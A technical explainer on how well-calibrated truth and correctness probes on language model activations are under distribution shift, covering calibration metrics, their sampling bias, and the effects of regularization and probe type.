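# Calibration of truth and correctness probes on language model activations under distribution shift

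## What these probes read and what their scores are supposed to mean

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which hold a good deal of information that never appears in the output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations. Truth probes predict whether a statement is true, and correctness probes predict whether the model's own answer to a question is right. The probe returns a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 sometimes does correspond to a 90 percent chance, but often nobody has checked, and the score can be badly miscalibrated on material unlike the probe's training data.

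The practice took shape in 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, for *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They ran the sentences through two language models, trained a small neural network on the activations from five topics at a time, and tested it on the sixth. It labelled 71 percent of sentences correctly with one model and 83 percent with the other, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They described the network's output as the probability that a statement is truthful, but they measured only accuracy and ranking. They acknowledged that choosing a stricter cut-off than 0.5 would require some form of calibration.

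*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) argues that true and false statements separate along a single direction in the larger LLaMA-2 models, so a simple weighted sum of the activations can tell them apart. It is less clear why a network trained only to predict text would develop this structure. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to show one possible route. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, keeping track of truth helps the model predict the next words.

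### From a sentence to a score

The model splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The tokens pass through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers for every token. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell used have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per list. A probe reads the list at a particular layer and token, called the activation vector h, so a description of the probe has to specify both.

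Marks and Tegmark read LLaMA-2-13B's activations at layer 15, at the full stop that ends the statement, and they chose this location based on a patching experiment. They ran the model on the true sentence "The city of Toronto is in Canada." and saved the activations. They then ran it on the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", swapped in the saved activations one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". As expected, swaps had an effect at the city name and at the very end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Swaps at the sentence's last word and full stop also had an effect. Those tokens are the same in both sentences, so Marks and Tegmark suppose that the activations there represent the truth of the whole statement.

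A linear probe has one weight for each entry of h, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds everything up and gets a logit:

z = w·h + b

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns the logit into a score. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses this form to score the options of multiple-choice questions. If, with invented numbers, the Chicago sentence gives w·h = −2.6 and b = 0.4, the logit is −2.2 and the score is 0.10. Since the logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), adding 1 to it multiplies the odds of "true" by about 2.7, and a logit of zero gives a score of 0.5. Changing b shifts every logit by the same amount. Some probes omit b, including those in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which tries many pairs of layer and token and keeps the pair that does best on held-out questions.

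The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so being in that range does not make the score a probability. Logistic regression, a common way to fit w and b, chooses the values that make the training labels as probable as possible, which pulls the scores towards the frequencies in the training data. Marks and Tegmark instead propose setting w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average of the false ones, which does not fit the length of w to any frequency.

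*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) lists the belief that all such probes provide calibrated probabilities among the field's flawed assumptions. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) also uses a difference of averages but omits the sigmoid, and states that its method does not give a probabilistic classifier by default.

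### True statements and right answers

A truth probe scores a statement that somebody supplies. The label comes from an atlas or a dictionary, and whoever builds the dataset decides how many of the statements are true. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false sentences by filling in a value from the wrong row of a table, and tested on sets in which half the sentences were true. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts their probe to multiple-choice questions by scoring each of the four options. If one option in four is right, the base rate of true statements is 25 percent, regardless of the model's ability.

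People assign truth labels based on what people know, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out. Anyone can check a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but the map doesn't show what the model retained about Bissau from its training. A score of 0.8 from a calibrated truth probe would therefore mean that 80 percent of the statements with that score are true, not that the model is 80 percent sure of them.

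Nor is the probe just a copy of the model's spoken verdict. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a probe judged 95.0 percent of a set of logic problems correctly, against 93.2 percent for the model's own answers, and on the 82 trials that the model got wrong the probe was right 63.4 percent of the time. (Those are accuracies and leave calibration open.)

A correctness probe scores the model's own answer. Researchers ask the model questions, grade its answers and train the probe on the grades, so the base rate depends on the model as well as the questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked six models which country a given city is in, and the share of right answers ranged from 45.8 to 80.3 percent. The share also varies widely for a single model from one set of questions to another. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports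 that Qwen3-14B was right in 72.9 percent of its answers on TriviaQA, a collection of general trivia, and in 6.6 percent on SimpleQA, a set of much harder factual questions.

Where a probe reads also affects what its score means. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read at the last token of the question, before any answer exists, so their score cannot depend on which answer the model later gives. Xi and colleagues read after the model's written reasoning and just before its answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes before and after the solution. The training labels can also differ. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trains on either a single right-or-wrong grade or the share of right answers over 50 attempts at the same question.

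With computer code, the two targets can have different labels for the same program. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had models write programs and then give a one-word verdict, yes or no, on whether each program was correct. They trained some probes to predict whether the program passes its tests and others to predict whether the verdict is right. When a model rejects a broken program, the program's label is 0 and the verdict's label is 1, so a probability for one target can't be used as a probability for the other.

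### Ranking and calibration

People want these scores so they can act on them. Azaria and Mitchell envisioned a system that marks a doubtful sentence for the reader or replaces it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad want the option of abstaining when confidence is low. Campos and colleagues would use the score to decide which programs to test or pass to a stronger model. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a low predicted chance of success triggers a question to a teacher model.

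Suppose checking an answer costs $1, a wrong answer that slips through costs $20, and checks catch every error. Checking then saves money on average when (1 − p) × 20 > 1, where p is the probability that the answer is right, so a user should check any answer with p below 0.95. This rule requires p to be a calibrated probability. If a score only ranks answers from worse to better, a user can still check the lowest-scoring tenth but can't tell from the scores how many errors remain in the rest.

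The rule requires calibration, which means that among all cases with score p, a fraction p are true or correct. Ranking is a weaker property, usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Four statements with invented scores can show the difference.

| Statement | In fact | Score | Score after adding 3 to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | true | 0.90 | 0.99 |
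| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | false | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| The Spanish word "carne" means "meat". | true | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| The city of Hanoi is in Poland. | false | 0.10 | 0.69 |

There are four ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the true one has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. It is the same in both columns because adding 3 to every logit doesn't change the order of the scores. Any other strictly increasing transformation would also leave it unchanged. But adding 3 raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.90, while half the statements are still false. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that the average of a calibrated set of scores must equal the share of positives, so the scores in the last column cannot be calibrated. Four cases are far too few to establish that the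 first set of scores is calibrated. Conversely, giving all four statements a score of 0.5 would make the scores perfectly calibrated on this small set, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and the scores would be useless for telling true statements from false ones.

Azaria and Mitchell got a result similar to the last column when they also tested their classifier on 245 sentences written by one of the models. Using activations from the 28th layer, it ranked true sentences above false ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76. But it scored about 70 percent of the sentences above 0.5, when 48.6 percent were true, and its accuracy was 64 percent. Raising the cut-off to about 0.88, a value they chose using part of the sentences, increased accuracy on the rest to 71 percent.

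Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report a starker case. Their trivia-trained probe for the model Ministral 8B reached an AUROC of 0.840 on the city questions, but its accuracy was 0.500 with the cut-off carried over from trivia, compared with 0.774 for a probe trained on the city questions. In both studies, the probe's ranking held up on the new material but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Neither study measured calibration on that material.

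### When the data change

Whether a probe is calibrated depends on the population of cases it is applied to. Moreo makes this explicit and adds that a classifier is unlikely to stay calibrated when the distribution changes. The literature distinguishes three kinds of change, and how calibration fails depends on which one occurred.

In label shift, the base rate changes while the distribution of activations within each class stays the same. For example, a truth probe might be trained on statements about cities, half of them true, and then run on an encyclopedia where nine in ten such statements are true. A statement that scores 0.5 has activations equally typical of both classes, but because true statements are now nine times as common as false ones, its real chance of being true is 0.9. Every score is too low, though the scores still rank statements in the same order. Prior correction can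 fix this by adding one constant to the logit.

Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, while the relation between activations and truth stays the same. It wouldn't harm the calibration of a perfect probe, but it can harm that of a real one, which reduces thousands of numbers to a single score and can give very different cases the same score. Suppose a correctness probe gives 0.7 both to questions about capitals, which the model gets right 90 percent of the time, and to questions about rivers, which it gets right 50 percent of the time. With equal numbers of each, 0.7 is calibrated. If nine in ten of the questions are about rivers instead, only 54 percent of the answers with that score are right, even though the model's accuracy on each topic hasn't changed.

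In concept shift, the relation between activations and truth changes. Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", and the two sets separated true from false in opposite directions. A probe that read only the direction learned from "larger than" would tend to score false "smaller than" statements higher than true ones, and no increasing transformation of the scores could correct that ranking. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separated true from false along a common direction.

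A user with unlabelled new data will rarely know which of these has happened, and real datasets can mix them. Xi and colleagues fitted a correctness probe on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to other data. On EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions, the model's accuracy dropped from 72.9 to 26.7 percent, but the probe stayed calibrated. Its expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between the score and the observed frequency of correct answers, was 0.014, compared with 0.015 on TriviaQA. This looks like a benign covariate shift, in which the new data contained many more questions the model could not answer and the activations already reflected that.

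On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the same probe still ranked well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its calibration error was 0.398. Xi and colleagues connect this with the base rate, since they had fitted the scale on data where 73 percent of answers were right, and 94 percent were right here. The change in base rate can hardly explain the whole error. Under pure label shift, right answers keep the scores they had, so a larger share of them should have pushed the average score above 0.73. With 94 percent right, an error of 0.398 requires an average between about 0.55 and 0.66, so right answers must have scored lower here than on trivia.

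## Measuring calibration and its sampling error

Researchers usually plot calibration as a reliability diagram. For a correctness probe, they collect the probe's scores on questions with graded answers and sort the answers into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Each bin becomes one point, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If scores match frequencies, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high, and a point above it means they are too low.

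Suppose a probe gives a score of 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 0.3 to another 50, of which 15 are right. The diagram then has one point at (0.3, 0.3), on the diagonal, and one at (0.9, 0.7), well below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |ȳ_b − p̄_b|

Here n is the number of cases, n_b is the number in bin b, p̄_b is their average score and ȳ_b is the share that are right. In the example, half the cases have a gap of 0.20 and half have no gap, so the ECE is 0.10.

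### What ECE leaves out

Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the error. If the first 50 answers had scored 0.5 instead of 0.9, the ECE would still be 0.10, but the scores would be too low instead of too high. Someone who checks only low-scoring answers will miss errors if scores are too high and check correct answers unnecessarily if scores are too low.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. If 25 of the answers with a score of 0.3 in the example were right, separate bins for the two scores would each have a gap of 0.20, so the ECE would be 0.20. With a single bin from 0 to 1, the average score and the share of right answers would both be 0.60, so the ECE would be zero. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. When they tested an image classifier on 25,000 pictures,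 they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

Finer bins don't reveal the error when different kinds of cases get the same score, as the questions about capitals and rivers did in the earlier example. A reliability diagram of all those questions together looks perfect at any bin width, and the error is visible only when each topic has its own diagram.

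The type of bin also affects the estimate. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, so if a probe scores nearly every case above 0.9, nearly every case falls into one bin. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of cases. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated classifiers whose true calibration error they knew, and found that equal-mass bins consistently gave estimates closer to the true error than equal-width bins did.

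Calibration of a truth probe can be measured using either the probability of "true" or the probability of the predicted label, and papers may not say which they used. The second option folds the scores, so a score of 0.1 for "true" counts as 0.9 for "false". Suppose half of the statements score 0.9 and 80 percent of them are true, while the other half score 0.1 and none are true. Every score is 0.10 too high. After folding, every statement has a score of 0.9, and the predicted label is right 80 percent of the time in the first half and 100 percent in the second. The average is 90 percent, so the folded ECE is zero. A fall in the base rate produces a general upward shift in the scores like this one, and folding can hide it completely.

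ECE ignores sharpness, which is how far scores spread from the base rate towards 0 and 1. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith et al., 2025) gives the example of a forecast that assigns the base rate to every input. This forecast has an ECE of zero but no sharpness.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss are older measures that take both calibration and sharpness into account. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the score and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Log loss is the average of −log p for right answers and −log(1 − p) for wrong ones. Both are proper, which means that no set of scores can beat the true probabilities on average (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). ECE is not proper, because replacing good scores with the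 base rate can lower it.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, give two standard ways of splitting any proper loss:

loss = calibration error + refinement error

loss = calibration error + uncertainty − sharpness

For the Brier score, calibration error is the average squared distance between each score and the observed frequency of right answers at that score. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after replacing every score with that frequency, so it depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is the base rate, and does not depend on the probe. The sharpness term is the spread of the observed frequencies around π, so a probe can't improve it just by making its scores more extreme.

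The original example has a Brier score of 0.23, made up of a calibration error of ½ × 0.20² = 0.02 and a refinement error of 0.21. In the second form, uncertainty is 0.25 and sharpness is 0.04, which again gives 0.02 + 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.23. A constant score of 0.5 would get 0.25, so the probe is somewhat better than the constant even though its ECE is worse. The probe's advantage is smaller under log loss, at 0.688 against 0.693 for the constant, because log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily. A wrong answer with a score of 0.999 adds almost 1 to the sum of squared errors but 6.9 to the sum of log losses.

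Brier scores from different datasets are hard to compare because base rates differ. Qwen3-14B did much better on TriviaQA than on SimpleQA, and always predicting the base rate would give a Brier score of about 0.20 on TriviaQA and 0.06 on SimpleQA. A correctness probe could therefore have a much lower Brier score on SimpleQA without being any better. The scaled Brier score removes this advantage by dividing the probe's Brier score by that of the constant prediction and subtracting the result from 1. If the probe scores 0.23 and the constant prediction scores 0.25, the scaled Brier score is 1 − 0.23/0.25 = 0.08.

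Researchers can also estimate the calibration part without bins. Berta and colleagues show that it equals the loss that the best possible transformation of the scores would remove, so a researcher can fit a correction on some labelled cases and measure how much it reduces the loss on others. If the correction is simple, such as temperature scaling, the estimate will miss any error that the correction cannot fix.

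### Intercept and slope

A more diagnostic approach is to fit a straight line on the logit scale. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* uses the usual form:

log-odds of a right answer = α + β × logit of the score

A calibrated probe has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, too high at the top and too low at the bottom, while a slope above 1 means they are too close to the middle. Many statisticians estimate α with β fixed at 1, so that α measures whether the scores are too high (negative α) or too low (positive α) overall.

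The two intercepts can differ a lot. In the example with 100 answers, fitting the slope and intercept together gives a slope of 0.56 and an intercept of −0.38, while fixing the slope at 1 gives an intercept of −0.67. Only the second intercept shows whether the scores are too high or too low overall. Suppose a probe's scores all lie between 0.9 and 0.99, and the joint fit gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a frequency of 0.75, so the scores are much too high on average, even though the joint intercept is at its ideal value of 0.

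Medicine has good examples of both faults because doctors often use risk models at hospitals that didn't supply the data to build them. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 new patients. It ranked them very well, with an AUROC of 0.91, and its slope of 0.93 was close to ideal. But its intercept was 0.81, and there were 23 percent more malignant tumours than its scores implied. Adding a constant to the logit would correct most of this underestimate.

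Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a coronary artery disease model that researchers tested at a hospital in Innsbruck. Its calibration intercept was −1.04 and its slope was 0.63, so its scores were too high overall and too extreme. The disease was more common in Innsbruck than in the original data, 44 percent against 31 percent. Pure label shift would have made an initially calibrated model's scores too low, so something else must have changed or gone wrong.

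The fitted line can have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 even when scores are too high in one range and too low in another, so the reliability diagram is still needed to show the shape of the curve.

### The error a perfect probe shows

All of these measures are estimated from a finite test set, and ECE tends to be too high when that set is small. Chance makes the observed frequency in each bin differ from the true one, and because ECE takes absolute values, these differences add up instead of averaging out.

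Because of sampling error, even a perfectly calibrated probe has an expected ECE of about 0.10 on 100 test cases split evenly across ten equal-width bins. In a bin where the true frequency is q, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/10). For a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The average gap is therefore 0.8 × 0.158, or about 0.13, at q = 0.5 and about 0.055 at q = 0.95. Averaging over all ten bins gives 0.10.

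With B bins and n cases spread evenly across them, the same calculation gives an expected ECE of about 0.32 × √(B/n).

| Test cases | Expected ECE of a perfect probe, 10 bins | Same, 15 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A common rule of thumb treats an ECE below 0.05 as good calibration. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, cite it for a final test split of about 100 items and ten equal-width bins. With so few items, the ECE of a perfect probe with evenly spread scores averages about 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.025, so the probe would rarely score below 0.05. Chance could not explain the ECE of 0.398 that Xi and colleagues found on MATH-500, because it would contribute only about 0.04 even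 with only 500 cases.

Roelofs and colleagues reached similar conclusions in simulations, using the square root of the average squared gap instead of the average absolute gap. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points required more than 10,000 cases.

The number of bins involves a tradeoff, since wide bins hide real calibration error and narrow ones add noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set.

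The noise also depends on the base rate, which can mislead studies of distribution shift. In a bin of ten answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy that arises by chance is about 0.13 if half the answers are right and 0.08 if nine in ten are right. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the same effect for squared error, where higher accuracy means less bias when accuracy is above 50 percent. If a model's accuracy falls from 90 to 50 percent between easy and hard questions, the measured ECE of its correctness probe can rise even if the probe is perfectly calibrated on both.

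### Removing the bias

For squared error there is a simple correction. If a bin holds n_b cases, chance alone contributes about ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1) to its squared gap, so the debiased estimator subtracts that amount:

Σ (n_b / n) × [(p̄_b − ȳ_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)]

In the example with 100 answers, the plain squared error is 0.020 and the debiased one is 0.016. Their square roots are 0.141 and 0.125. Neither root is comparable with the ECE of 0.10, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with bins of roughly equal mass, the number of cases needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins with the plain estimator, but only in proportion to the square root of that number with the debiased estimator.

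The ordinary ECE needs an approximate correction. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes one. It treats the observed frequency in each bin as the true frequency, uses a normal distribution to estimate how much chance would inflate the gap between confidence and frequency, and subtracts that amount. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that debiased estimates can be slightly negative. A perfectly calibrated probe has a true ECE of zero, so an estimate that is right on average for it must sometimes fall below zero.

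Roelofs and colleagues propose another estimator, which keeps adding equal-mass bins until the observed frequencies stop rising from each bin to the next. It did better than the debiased estimator on realistic, miscalibrated image classifiers but worse on perfectly calibrated ones. It assumes that higher scores go with higher frequencies, which may not hold under concept shift. If a probe ranks false statements above true ones on new material, the method stops at a single bin and only compares the average score with the base rate. If those are equal, the reported error is zero even though the ranking is reversed.

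### Intervals

The bootstrap is the usual way to put an interval on a measure. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) describes a procedure in which the researcher draws cases from the test set with replacement until the new set is as large as the old one, recomputes the measure, and repeats this many times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results give a 95 percent interval. If a correction was fitted on the test data, the researcher has to refit it for every new set, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the correction.

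When resampling to estimate an interval, it is safer to draw whole questions, keeping each question's options, paraphrases and repeated answers together. If a truth probe scores four options for each of 100 questions, it produces 400 scores, but the four scores from one question are related, since odd wording can affect them all. Drawing scores individually treats them as independent, which usually makes the interval too narrow. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) similarly resample whole videos to get intervals for the ranking performance (AUROC) of a probe that predicts whether a video clip contains the evidence needed to answer a question.

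Resampling whole questions does not remove the bias in ECE. The bootstrap treats the test set as the population, so it keeps the chance gaps between confidence and accuracy that make a good probe look miscalibrated, and each new draw adds more noise. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found in simulations with 100 cases that bootstrap intervals contained the true error much too rarely when that error was small. They derived an interval from the debiased squared error. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval was 2.97 to 11.30 percent, which suggests miscalibration, while their interval was 0 to 8.27 percent, which is compatible with perfect calibration. Their method assumes independent cases, so it doesn't directly apply to several scores from one question.

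### Comparing studies of shift

Suppose one study reports an ECE of 0.08 on 100 statements and another reports 0.05 on 1,000, both with ten equal-width bins and evenly spread scores. A perfectly calibrated probe would have an expected ECE of 0.10 in the first study and 0.03 in the second. Only the second study's ECE is above its expected value, so that study has the stronger evidence of miscalibration even though its ECE is lower.

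Such a comparison requires a study to report the number of cases and of separate questions, how it formed the bins, whether it used absolute or squared gaps, and whether it corrected for bias. It should also report the same measures on data like the probe's training data, preferably with the same number of cases, because a change in ECE may otherwise come from the size of the test set. The study should describe both datasets, including their base rates, and the kind of shift the authors think separates them. If the authors fitted a cut-off or a correction, they should say which data they used.

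Calibration results should be reported with AUROC, the average score, the intercept (and which kind), the slope, and a reliability diagram that shows how many cases are in each bin. For a precise curve, the 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues mentions a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases, and it considers reporting only the intercept and slope defensible for smaller sets. Even those can be very uncertain. In *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques*, a test on 160 women, 23 of whom had the condition, gave a slope of 0.56 with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 1.09. That interval includes both the ideal slope of 1 and values that indicate extreme overconfidence.

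## How regularization and the type of probe set the spread of scores

The direction of a linear probe's weight vector w determines the order in which the probe ranks statements, and the vector's length determines how far the scores spread towards 0 and 1. Suppose a probe gives three statements logits of −1, 0.5 and 2, so their scores are 0.27, 0.62 and 0.88. Tripling w and b triples the logits, and the scores become 0.05, 0.82 and 0.998. AUROC and accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5 don't change. But if the first probe is calibrated, the second has a calibration slope of 1/3 and is badly overconfident.

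A long weight vector also makes a probe more sensitive to distribution shift. If the mean activation on a new subject differs from the old mean by δ, the mean logit shifts by w·δ, so tripling w triples the shift. Researchers mostly control the vector's length indirectly, through the amount of training data, the regularization penalty and the type of probe.

### Training data that a probe can separate perfectly

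Probes often have more weights than training examples. For example, a probe that reads 4,096 activations has 4,096 weights, but might be trained on only 800 statements. Unless some of the statements' activation vectors are linear combinations of others, some weight vector w will give every true statement a logit of 1 and every false one a logit of −1. Such a w would exist even if the labels were shuffled at random, so perfect accuracy on the training data is no evidence that the probe has learned anything about truth.

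Perfect separation also leaves the length of w undetermined. Logistic regression minimizes log loss, and a true statement contributes 0.31 to that loss at a logit of 1, 0.007 at a logit of 5, and 0.00005 at a logit of 10. Making w longer therefore always lowers the training loss, so no length is best. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes how the weights then grow without limit during training, and nearly all scores end up close to 0 or 1. The direction of w, however, approaches that of what Marks and Tegmark call the maximum margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. The ranking of statements can therefore be stable while their scores keep moving towards 0 and 1.

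Training data can be linearly separable even when there are somewhat more examples than activations. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, studied Gaussian inputs with labels so noisy that even the best possible classifier would be wrong 35 percent of the time. The training data remained separable up to about 2.4 examples per dimension, or about 9,800 statements for 4,096 activations. The threshold is higher for cleaner labels, which are easier to separate. Below the threshold, a score of 0.75 from unpenalized logistic regression corresponded to a true frequency of about 0.5. In this case w is so long that intermediate scores occur only right beside the boundary, where either label is about equally likely.

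The usual remedy is a penalty on the weights. L2 regularization adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so making w longer eventually raises the penalty more than it lowers the average loss. In the software library scikit-learn, the parameter C sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses either C = 0.01 or C = 0.1 for its correctness probes. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) also uses 0.1, but with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and sets many weights to zero. The same C can therefore produce quite different scores in the two studies.

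Early stopping has a similar effect. Training usually starts from small weights, with all scores near 0.5, and the scores spread out as it proceeds. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) set aside a tenth of their training questions and keep the version of the probe with the lowest log loss on them. If w were too long, this loss would be high because the probe would make confident errors on those questions.

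### Overconfidence even with plenty of data

Bai and colleagues' main theorem concerns the opposite case, with many more examples than dimensions. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian, that a true weight vector w* generates the labels through the sigmoid, and that logistic regression is fit without a penalty. They let the number of examples n and the number of dimensions d grow together, with d/n fixed at a small value, and prove that the scores are too extreme even though the model has exactly the right form. Among cases with a score p above 0.5, the frequency of positives is lower than p by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, and below 0.5 it is higher by a similar amount.

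There are two reasons for this. The fitted vector is longer than w*, and it points slightly away from w* because it has partly fitted noise in the training labels. If the angle between them is θ and the fitted logit is z, the true logit is on average

(‖w*‖ / ‖w‖) × cos θ × z

and individual cases scatter around that average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that w* has length 2, the fitted vector is 20 percent longer, and cos θ is 0.9. A score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20, and the average true logit is 0.75 times that, or 1.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. The scatter reduces the observed frequency further, to about 0.81, because the sigmoid flattens towards 1 and cases above the average gain less than cases below it lose.

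In simulations with 100 dimensions, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence at every d/n they tried, from 0.01 to 0.25, and it grew with d/n. They also found it when they fitted 25,000 small photographs of 3,072 numbers each, although photographs are not Gaussian and their true labels need not follow a logistic model. Overconfidence isn't universal, however. They constructed a replacement for the sigmoid that gives slight underconfidence for scores between 0.50 and 0.51.

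Real activations have very unequal scales and are correlated with one another, contrary to the theorem's assumptions. For unpenalized logistic regression, these differences alone do not change the result, because any invertible linear transformation of the inputs leaves the fitted scores unchanged. The result still assumes that the activations are Gaussian and that their relation to truth is logistic.

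Most practical probes do have a penalty, and Clarté and colleagues analysed this case. They again used Gaussian inputs, but generated labels with a probit model, which replaces the sigmoid with a similar curve based on the normal distribution. As λ increased, the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident. A very strong penalty shrinks w almost to zero and leaves every score near 0.5, however good the direction of w is.

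At some intermediate λ, the scores have about the right spread, but the usual way of choosing λ may not find it. Clarté and colleagues compared the λ that minimizes classification error with the λ that minimizes log loss, both on validation data. The two choices gave nearly the same error and loss on test data, but for most settings, choosing by log loss gave much less overconfidence at a score of 0.75. It sometimes caused mild underconfidence when there were few examples per dimension. With many examples per dimension and noisier labels, choosing by error gave better calibration.

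Better calibration did not always mean better scores for individual cases. Clarté and colleagues computed the ideal probability for each case by averaging the predictions of all possible weight vectors, in proportion to how plausible each vector was given the training data. Cases with the same score differed more in their ideal probabilities when the regularization strength λ was chosen to minimize log loss than when it was chosen to minimize classification error.

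### The scale that each kind of probe yields

Logistic regression is at least trained to output a probability, because log loss is a proper score. With enough data and a correctly specified model, its logits approach the true log-odds. A regularization penalty changes the training objective to favour scores closer to the base rate.

Ridge regression fits the 0 and 1 labels directly, using squared error and an L2 penalty but no sigmoid. Squared error is also a proper scoring rule, and it keeps the weights from growing without limit on separable data because it penalizes outputs above 1 even for true statements. An output of 3 for a true statement, for example, has a loss of 4. But the output is a linear function of the activations, so it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a linear probe in much the same way on the activations of a language model that judges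 answers, and clips the outputs to between 0 and 1. Every output above 1 then becomes a score of exactly 1, which is a correct probability only if the probe is never wrong in such cases.

Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe has no natural probability scale. Its weights are the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and a sigmoid turns the weighted sum of the centred activations into a score. Suppose the two averages are 4 units apart. A statement 1 unit from the midpoint towards the true average gets a logit of 4 × 1 = 4 and a score of 0.98. Doubling every activation would add no information about whether the statement is true, but it would put the averages 8 units apart and the statement 2 units from the midpoint, raising the logit to 16 and the score to almost 1.

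A Gaussian model can supply the missing scale. If both classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same spread, the correct logit is the distance between the averages times the distance from the midpoint, divided by the variance. This gives 4 × 1 / 4 = 1 in the original units and 8 × 2 / 16 = 1 after doubling, so the score is 0.73 either way. Marks and Tegmark use the full version of this correction, which multiplies by the inverse of the covariance matrix and is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis. They apply it only when the training and test statements come from the same dataset, and otherwise use the plain difference between the averages. Their comparisons report accuracy, not calibration. With 800 statements and 4,096 activations, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse unless it is regularized, which again affects the length of the weights.

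Another option is to use labelled data to fit a link, a function that converts the raw output to a probability. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) models individual activations with Gaussian distributions, then combines the results with a penalized logistic regression. The regression sets the final scale, so its penalty matters as much as it does in an ordinary logistic probe.

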